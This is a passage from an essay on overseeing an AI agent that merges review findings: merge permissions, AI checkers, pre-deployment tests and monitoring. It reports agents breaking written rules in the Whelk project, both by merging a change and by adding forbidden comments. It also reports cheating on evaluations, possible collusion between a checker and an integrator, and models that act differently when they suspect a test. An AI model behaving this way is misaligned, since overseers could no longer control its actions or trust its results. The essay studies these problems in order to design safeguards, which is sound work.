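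Somebody has to write the tests and pay for the computing time, and a test catches only faults in the behaviour it covers. An agent may also pass by exploiting a weakness in the task or its environment, without doing what the test was meant to confirm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The merging agent should therefore be unable to edit the tests, and the company should keep some of them hidden from it.

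### Who holds permission to merge

These checks don't help if the integrator can release the result without them. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a case where a written rule failed to prevent this. Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, a set of apps and a server written mostly by AI agents. He told the agents never to merge a change into the shared version, but on 24 September one did. Four days later he enforced the rule through a permission on the server, which now blocks agents from merging. Between then and 17 November, no agent merged anything.

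Another of his rules, against writing comments in the code, was only written in a file, and within seven weeks the agents had added about 1,200 comments. In his experience, agents follow written rules until they have a good local reason to break them, and they can usually find one. One project over a few weeks isn't much data, but the difference is easy to explain, because a server accepts or rejects a request based on who sent it, whatever the reason for it.

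A panel of reviewer agents reads every change to Whelk and posts its findings, but its verdict is only advisory. Grazier explains that an agent can find a problem but "cannot decide that the problem is acceptable". In the terms of the disposition list, only he may reject a finding.

This has made him the bottleneck. He keeps each branch under 1,500 hand-written lines so that he can read it carefully, and he has forbidden the agents to suggest that he check only a sample. He thinks a long queue means the work was divided into pieces that were too large. This is reasonable for someone who can slow down his own project, but a company with twenty modules and a release date may have to check only a sample.

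The permission prevents unauthorised releases but not badly informed ones. A manager who holds the only key to the payment system and reads only the integrator's page would still have released the double refund. The server could refuse any release whose disposition check has an open flag, even if a person has approved it. It also has to keep agents from accessing the credentials of the people who hold the permission.

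### Does an AI checker only move the trust?

Several of these measures use one AI agent to check another. If nobody can verify the checker's verdict, the manager has only moved their trust from the integrator to a checker that may be just as careless or dishonest. Whether adding a checker leaves the manager better off can partly be calculated.

Suppose the integrator has dropped one finding. A manager who compares five random reports with the page will miss the omission 75% of the time. Now suppose there is also an AI checker that overlooks 30% of dropped findings. If the manager keeps sampling, both will miss the omission in 0.30 × 0.75 ≈ 23% of cases. If the manager stops sampling, the checker alone will miss it in 30% of cases, which is still fewer than the 75% missed without a checker.

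A checker is less useful if it tends to overlook the same findings as the integrator. A checker that misses 30% of omissions in a test might miss 80% of those this integrator makes, which leaves a manager who has stopped sampling worse off than before. If the two agents collude, the checker reports none of the omissions.

An AI checker is worth having if it uses a different model from the integrator and has its own access to the reports, and if the manager keeps sampling merge decisions. It should not be able to rewrite the page, because that would make it an integrator too. People also have to measure how often it is wrong. Medical experts did this for MedAgentAudit's automated auditor and found it somewhat too strict.

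A checker's job can also be easier to verify than the integrator's. If the checker reports that the double refund is missing, the manager can confirm this in a minute. The manager has to trust a report that nothing is missing, unless the checker also quotes the sentence on the page that states each finding. A program can look up the quotes, and a person can read a few of them. The manager then has to take much less on trust from the checker than from the integrator.

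### What testing an integrator beforehand can't settle

A company could test the integrator before relying on it. It might prepare a hundred sets of reports, plant a warning in each set, and count how many warnings appear in the merged reports. This will expose a bad integrator, but a good score is harder to interpret because the integrator may behave differently when the reports look like a test.

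Current models often suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by UK AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

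Telling an agent that its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

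Models don't always look better in tests, however. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective had opposite effects. This fits with the Fable result, since the added line also named what the benchmark measured. A model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

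Real reports from past releases, with planted findings that look like the rest, would test for omissions better than a set of nineteen clean reports and one alarming one. An integrator can easily recognise that set as a test, and if it does, it will probably keep the warning. The company then learns little about how the integrator treats a dull remark in an ordinary release.

Monitoring the integrator in use may become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Monitors commonly read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The disposition check has an advantage here because it compares the stored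 reports with the page and does not use the integrator's reasoning.

OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the limits of each. The nearest equivalent for an integrator is to test it before use, then keep comparing randomly chosen reports from real releases with the pages it wrote. An integrator that suspects it is being tested has fewer cues to react to in the second check, because the work is real and nobody selects the reports until the page is finished.
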